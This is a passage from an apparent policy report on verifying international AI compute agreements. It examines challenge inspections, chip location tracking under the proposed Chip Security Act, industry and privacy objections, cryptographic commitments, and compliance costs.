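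The main weakness is the approval process. A challenge inspection would need the consent of every member of an executive council, which at first would consist of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. A veto would look suspicious, but it would still keep the inspectors out. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this better, because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of its executive council vote to stop it.

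The draft also allows no more than 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If satellite images and electricity records produced a list of 1,000 suspicious buildings with one hidden data centre among them, 20 random visits would have a 2% chance of finding it, so inspectors would need much better evidence of where to look.

People who work on a secret project could report it. The draft agreement would cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped someone from reporting a violation, and would offer asylum to informants and their families. There is a precedent in a 1992 American law that made up to 750 visas available to weapons scientists and other experts from the former Soviet Union. The report on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 lists 199 authors. If each member of a team that size had an independent 1% chance of reporting the project, the chance of at least one report would be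 86%. For a hand-picked team of 20, it would be at most 18%.

Verification doesn't have to catch every violation to discourage cheating. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a rule from computer security, under which cheating is deterred when

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain.

To deter a violation, the penalty would have to be more than 50 times the gain if the chance of detection were 2%, but only slightly larger than the gain if the chance were 86%. Deterrence is less certain if a government believes that winning the race to advanced AI would put it beyond punishment. Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine how other countries should respond to a violation, though that response largely determines the penalty.

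### What nuclear and chemical inspections suggest

Rival states have accepted intrusive checks under earlier treaties. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let inspectors spend 13 years at the gates of certain missile factories, where they could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles. The START I treaty on long-range nuclear weapons led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities.

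Secret sites have been a greater problem. The IAEA has relied on intelligence from its members, including about Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment. In 1993, intelligence also gave it good grounds to demand a special inspection in North Korea, but North Korea refused and the inspectors had no way to force entry. The country later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.

Countries may also not use their right to a challenge inspection. As of 2025, no country had requested one under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which had been in force for more than 25 years. Requesting an inspection implies an accusation against another government, which is a serious step, and the accuser may have to reveal how it learned about the site. An AI agreement might work better if short-notice visits were routine, so that requesting one would not be an accusation.

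Negotiators have sometimes limited a treaty to what they could check. The 1963 test ban left underground nuclear tests legal because they were hard to detect. An AI agreement could similarly begin with a high limit on training compute and lower it as detection improved. However, algorithms would keep improving in the meantime, so developers could train more capable models without exceeding the limit.

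The computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls by two-thirds every year, but the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not, so the comparison with nuclear weapons fails here. Enriching uranium or separating plutonium can also leave traces that inspectors can collect with a cloth, whereas running a data centre leaves no such traces. Chemical weapons inspectors had 97 declared production facilities to cover. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 MW, which is enough to power about 100 H100s, and most of them exist for ordinary business. Destroying missiles or nerve gas also removes the threat they pose, but destroying a data centre does not remove copies of the model weights it has already produced.

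### What governments have agreed so far

No government has yet agreed to let another count its AI chips or inspect its data centres. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to verify compliance. The draft treaty acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for an agreement of its kind did not exist.

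An agreement would not need every country to join. MIRI argues that a coalition could hold back countries outside it if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips, is a special case because many governments don't recognise it as a state. It already accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States, and the draft treaty suggests a similar arrangement for AI.

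The draft also sets out smaller steps that could come first. The United States and China would start by tracking their own chips and making limited declarations. Later, they would exchange confidential annual lists of their data centres' locations and capacities. Each country could check the other's list against its own satellite images before either had to admit an inspector.

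## Costs to competitiveness and privacy

Even a confidential list of data centres would show a rival government where a country keeps its computing power. Companies have similar worries about tracking and also expect it to reduce their sales. The evidence is hard to interpret because the United States has restricted chip sales for four years but has barely begun to track chips, and lobbyists often discuss the two together. For example, ITI (2025), a trade association for technology companies, warned in a letter that chip tracking, export restrictions and limits on cloud access could all hold back the spread of American AI.

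### Lost sales

The chip industry's main objection to the Chip Security Act is that foreign customers would trust American chips less. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2026) said in its statement against the bill that "complex, costly, and unproven security features" could undermine that trust. CCIA, SIA, and other trade associations had already asked Congress to have the industry and NIST, the government's standards body, evaluate the technology before requiring it.

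Nvidia has lost sales in China. *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes Jensen Huang as saying that the company had about 95% of the market before the export controls. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia had 34% and Huawei had 28%, according to the research firm IDC (*Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%*, TechNode, 2026). China Money Network reported from the same study that Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to China in those six months, 44% fewer than a year earlier, which implies a drop from about 1.2 million.

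Tracking laws can't explain Nvidia's decline in China, because none was in force. IDC attributes the decline to Washington's restrictions and Beijing's promotion of local chips. By the time President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 in China, Beijing was already encouraging companies to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, so lifting a ban may not bring the customers back. Unit sales overstate how far China has replaced Nvidia. Li (2026) reported in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese chips had passed half of the home market, while Nvidia kept its lead in training the most advanced models.

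The November 2026 rule on remote access had a quicker effect. The chip research company SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to the news site AIAIAI.FYI (2026). SemiAnalysis's article *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) relays reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order, and banks paused loans for related projects.

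The $12.58 billion covers only about two weeks, and some of the delayed business may resume once BIS grants licences. Part of that business was presumably renting chips to Chinese companies, which the rule was meant to restrict. The figure therefore measures the cost of requiring licences and is almost no use for estimating the cost of checking a chip's location.

If tracking worked, chipmakers would lose their sales to smugglers. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took 466,000 chips to China in 2024 and 2025, which would have been worth about $14 billion at $30,000 each. The CAIS Action Fund quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". Nvidia would lose less than $14 billion if lawful buyers wanted the same chips, and a company would find it hard to ask Congress to protect illegal sales.

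A safety regime would avoid most of these losses, because it could let Chinese developers buy any chip as long as they met the same standard as American developers. But chipmakers would lose sales everywhere under an agreement that capped training, such as MIRI's draft treaty. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, so nobody would need 100,000 chips for a single run.

### Whether tracking could increase exports

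Supporters of the Chip Security Act claim that it would raise sales. An August 2025 version of the bill (House Rules Committee, 2025) suggests that security mechanisms could allow more flexible export controls and "larger shipments" to partner countries. The CAIS Action Fund argues that if the US government can't tell which buyers are diverting chips, it has to restrict a whole region or tolerate smuggling, and that restrictions give honest buyers a reason to look for Chinese suppliers.

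The November rule fits the first part of that argument. Because smugglers might divert chips through Thailand, even an honest Thai company now has to apply for a licence. A reply showing that its chips were still in Thailand would directly address BIS's stated concern.

Six companies that specialise in tracking sensitive shipments made the same case in a letter to Congress in June 2026, according to NBC News. They predicted higher sales, faster export approvals and larger supply contracts, and acknowledged that they would benefit because they develop location technology (Sputnik (2026)).

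The argument is plausible, but exporters have no assurance that BIS would keep its side of the bargain. The August 2025 text says only that the mechanisms "may help" detect smuggling. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, recommends a voluntary version in which companies that verify their end users get simpler access to American chips. BIS could make that offer concrete by promising, for example, a decision within 30 days for any buyer whose existing chips had passed location checks. If few buyers accepted, that would be good evidence for the industry's view that customers dislike tracking.

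### Back doors and kill switches

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. A back door is a hidden way into a system. CSIS reports that the regulator cited claims by American experts that someone could track the chips' users or disable the chips remotely. Nvidia denied it and said its policy was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Suspicion of tracking may have cost Nvidia some Chinese sales before any tracking law existed, although Beijing also had its own chipmakers to promote.

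The industry fears that friendlier countries will react the same way. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, Mike Flynn of ITI predicts that Chinese companies would advertise their chips as "tracking-free". Gong (2025), in *Will your next chip come with a tracker?*, has already told readers of the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN that the bill threatens global supply chains. CSIS compares the situation to that of the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly over worries about American control through its software.

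Flynn himself calls allies' present doubts about American technology unfounded, but customers can leave over unfounded fears just as easily. For now, they would struggle to find another supplier, because four American companies use nearly all the memory and packaging that AI chips need, and Huawei's output is tiny beside Nvidia's. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* also describes Chinese competitors as far behind in quality and scale. The risk of losing customers will grow if those competitors catch up.

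Supporters reply that the Act rules out a kill switch and that timing a signal doesn't need one. Both are correct, but a buyer who expects to keep a chip for five years also has to consider later laws. Newsroom America reports that Representative Bill Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate, which would be verified before they could connect. Flynn points out that the version of the Act before the House committee in 2026 also mentioned possible "workload verification methods", which would check what the chips were computing.

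This is a bigger problem for safety verification than for export control. An export agency may only need to know which country a chip is in, but a safety regulator would eventually want the workload checks, and perhaps the licences, that buyers fear. Unlike an American law, an agreement between the United States and China could require the same features in both countries' chips. That could reduce the commercial damage, because no major supplier could then sell a chip without them.

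### Security weaknesses

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington policy group, argues that the Act would make chips less secure. Manufacturers sell the same chips at home and abroad, so someone who found a flaw in the tracking feature could locate the chips in American military or hospital systems. In the worst case, an attacker could use the feature to shut the chips down. The Senate's version of the bill would also have officials study ways to "modify the functionality" of smuggled chips, which the group fears would lead to a kill switch.

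CSIS cites the Clipper chip as a warning. The US National Security Agency developed Clipper in 1993 to encrypt calls and data while leaving the government a way to read them. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in that access feature, and only one commercial phone used the chip. According to CSIS, European and Asian companies won customers by marketing their alternatives as more private.

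A timing check is much less intrusive than the Clipper chip was, because the signed reply contains nothing about the customer's data. The CAIS Action Fund says that the chip's owner could control the software, and that the software would use secure channels Nvidia already operates. The check would still work under the owner's control, because the owner can't forge a signature and switching the software off only produces a missing reply. The registry holds only the public half of each key, so someone who stole it couldn't impersonate any of the chips.

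The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law also expects tracking to need extra components, more power and some of the chip's computing time. New security hardware could need all three, but a timing check would need very little of any of them. A chip that stopped for 10 milliseconds every hour to sign a number for the check would lose about 0.0003% of its working time.

Some risk remains because any new software can contain bugs, and the servers that collect replies would hold the locations of the world's AI chips to within about 50 miles, which foreign spies would want. The bill would let military sites and other sensitive data centres avoid both problems by accepting on-site audits instead.

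The Clipper chip is a better comparison for chips that stop working without a licence. If each licence lasted 30 days, an attacker who kept the licensing system offline for a month could stop every chip that depended on it, including those in hospitals. A regulator could reduce this risk by keeping a backup system in another country or issuing longer licences, but longer licences would also let smuggled chips run for longer.

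### What each kind of record reveals

Even a secure tracking system discloses information to the people who are supposed to receive it.

| Source of information | What it discloses | Who receives it | What they could infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Owners, sites, numbers of chips and sales | A government or international body | The size and timing of a company's next training run, and who supplies whom |
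| Location check | Which chip replied, its rough position and when it was online | The chipmaker or whoever runs the servers | When a new site opens, and when chips move or fail |
| Cloud rental records | Each tenant's name and chip-hours | The cloud company, and a regulator above some limit | A start-up's spending, or a drug company's sudden interest in AI |
| Power readings from chips | When the chips train, pause and restart | The verifier | Training schedules and failed runs |
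| Training record, if the verifier sees it in full | Data, settings and saved weights | The verifier | Nearly everything a competitor would need |
| On-site audit | Test results, logs, messages and interviews | The auditor, with a shorter version for the public | Unreleased products, research methods and disputes among staff |

The registry could be commercially valuable even if it contained no technical secrets. If a rival learned that a developer had just received 100,000 H100s at one site, it could work out that the developer could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about a month. The rival could then bring forward its own product launch.

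Location checks reveal the least information. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, written while she was at the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) argues that a timing check can confirm where a chip is without sending any other data. The CAIS Action Fund adds that chip operators already record each GPU's temperature and power use, and that the power data can reveal when a company is training a model. The comparison is fair in terms of the data collected, but customers have mostly chosen that monitoring for their own benefit and can stop it.

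The CAIS Action Fund also says that location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That is true of the Act's basic requirement, but buyers can't rule out that the Commerce Department will also set up the optional registry and collect the data itself.

Licence applications can reveal more than location checks do. A critique from Fudan University in Shanghai objects that BIS's review of data centres would make applicants disclose the site's purpose, their business model, the companies renting the chips and the architecture of the models. A foreign company might reasonably worry that American officials would share such details with its American competitors.

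Little of this information is personal, because data about a rack in a data centre reveals almost nothing about any private individual. Cloud identity checks and audits can expose more. The checks may involve the passports of people who rent chips in their own names. An auditor who searches a developer's logs for dangerous uses of a model may also read what ordinary customers asked it about their health or marriages.

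### Ways to disclose less

The simplest remedy is to report location less precisely. A server could report to BIS only that a chip was outside China, and delete the timings. This would hardly hinder an export agency, but it would make a safety inspector's job much harder, because the inspector has to find the right building. Even a circle with a radius of 50 miles covers about 20,000 square kilometres.

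Another option is to give the records to an independent custodian who answers only agreed questions, such as whether any company has more chips than it declared. The custodian could encrypt the records and split the key so that nobody could open them unless several parties agreed. This would keep a company's details away from officials who don't need them, but officials could no longer browse the data for patterns that nobody had thought to ask about, which is how investigators sometimes find fraud. In a treaty, a government that held part of the key could also block a search of its own companies' records. The custodian would also be an obvious target for hackers.

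Cryptography can go further and let a developer prove that it obeyed a rule while revealing little else. Suppose a rule limits a company's total training, and the company wants to hide how much it does at each site. For each site, it publishes a "commitment", a number that locks in a figure without showing it:

C = gˣ × hʳ

Here x is the site's chip-hours, r is a random number that the company keeps secret, and g and h are suitably chosen public numbers. The arithmetic uses only the remainder after dividing by a large prime number. The number r hides x. The company can't change its figure later, because nobody knows a practical way to find a different x that would produce the same C.

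Multiplying two commitments adds the figures inside them:

C₁ × C₂ = g^(x₁ + x₂) × h^(r₁ + r₂).

If four sites used 2, 5, 1 and 4 million chip-hours, the company could reveal the total of 12 million and the sum of its random numbers. The verifier would multiply the four commitments and check that the result matched these two figures. At 40% of capacity, 12 million H100-hours come to 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the company can't have passed 10²⁶. The verifier would learn nothing about any single site. A zero-knowledge proof could also hide the total, showing only that it was below the 69 million hours needed for 10²⁶ FLOP.

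These proofs are reliable only if the figures that go into them are accurate and complete. A company that left out a fifth site would still produce a valid proof about the other four, so the verifier would also need a registry of existing chips and signed records from those chips showing how long they ran. Proving a sum takes little computation, but proving every step of a large training run would take many times more than the run itself. A sealed cluster that repeats part of the run and releases only a yes or no, as in Shavit's scheme, is more practical, but both sides then have to trust the cluster. With either method, the verifier learns only the answer to the question it asked, so it has no chance to notice something unexpected.

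The last remedy is for Congress to bar agencies from using chip records for tax, trade negotiations or competition cases, set a date for deleting them, and punish leaks. Officials would have to ignore some wrongdoing that the records revealed. These legal limits might reassure an American company that could sue if an agency broke them, but they would do little for a Chinese company whose records were in Washington. Technical remedies therefore matter more for an international agreement.

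### Who pays

Location checks look cheap for the industry as a whole. CSIS estimates that the firmware update would cost under $1 million and that a global network of 100 to 500 trusted servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The server costs match an IAPS estimate that Transformer reports. The top figure is the price of about 400 H100s. If the world's stock grows from 20 million to 60 million H100-equivalents in 2026, a charge of 31 cents on each new one would cover that figure. Transformer notes that an earlier demonstration on H100s used ordinary Google cloud servers, so the true cost may be lower.

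Changes to the chip itself would cost more. Designing an advanced AI chip costs more than $500 million, according to CSIS, and major changes take two or three years to reach production. A manufacturer that had to add a security feature late in that process could lose sales while customers waited.

CSIS also lists ongoing compliance work, such as audits, incident plans, and coordination between lawyers, engineers and sales staff. Much of this costs about the same however many chips a company has. Suppose it comes to $300,000 a year, an invented but modest figure for two employees and an outside audit. Each year, a cloud company with 100,000 chips would pay $3 a chip, a small one with 300 would pay $1,000, and a university with 60 would pay $5,000, a sixth of the price of an H100. The large company could absorb the cost, but the small one would have to raise its prices or stop renting out AI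 chips.

A high threshold avoids most of these costs. The remote access rule exempts data centres that provide Chinese companies with no more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing. The Commerce Department drafted a broader export rule and then withdrew it. According to 3DTested, that rule would have sped up approval for shipments of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and asked for detailed disclosure only from larger installations. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) limited the requirements to chips marketed for AI data centres, which would exempt people who buy graphics cards for games.

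Exempting owners of fewer than 1,000 H100s would also weaken a safety regulator's oversight only slightly at first. Running at 40% of capacity for a year, 1,000 chips can complete about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far short of 10²⁶. Ownership is so concentrated that the rule would still cover most of the world's computing power. The regulator would have to count chips under common ownership together, since one owner could otherwise split enough chips for a 10²⁶ FLOP run among nine shell companies with 900 each.

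The exemption would become harder to defend as algorithms improved. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a limit of 1,000 chips would have to drop to about 110 after two years to cover the same models. Many university clusters would then fall under the rule. MIRI's limit of 16 H100s would cover individual laboratories from the start. Once the rule applied to universities, a government that wanted academic research to continue would probably have to pay for their compliance work or let them share one monitored cluster.

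The American rules already affect companies of similar size unequally. In the five countries added in November, a local cloud company needs a licence for advanced chips, while one with an American parent generally doesn't. Nanos and colleagues report that some data-centre operators who had signed Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. The halted shipments and frozen loans will most hurt companies with only one building and one lender.

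The table compares the main measures on enforceability, commercial cost and intrusion. The ratings are rough and assume a threshold high enough to exempt small owners.

| Measure | Enforceability | Commercial cost | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Good for new chips, poor for those already sold | Low | Moderate, since it shows who owns what |
| Timing-based location check | Good for telling countries apart, but untested against cheating on a large scale | Low, unless buyers leave | Low |
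| Ban on chip sales | Moderate, because smuggling continues | High | Low |
| Licences for remote access | Moderate, if cloud companies know who their tenants are | High in the countries affected | Moderate to high, depending on what applicants must disclose |
| Export controls on weights | Poor once a copy has left | Moderate | Moderate, because of security checks on sites and staff |
| Workload checks | Promising in small trials | Moderate | High, unless a sealed system releases only the result |
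| Chips that need a licence to run | Good, if the chip resists tampering | Potentially high, because buyers fear a shutdown | Low in data, high in control |
| On-site audits | Good where auditors have full access, poor for hidden projects | Moderate | High |
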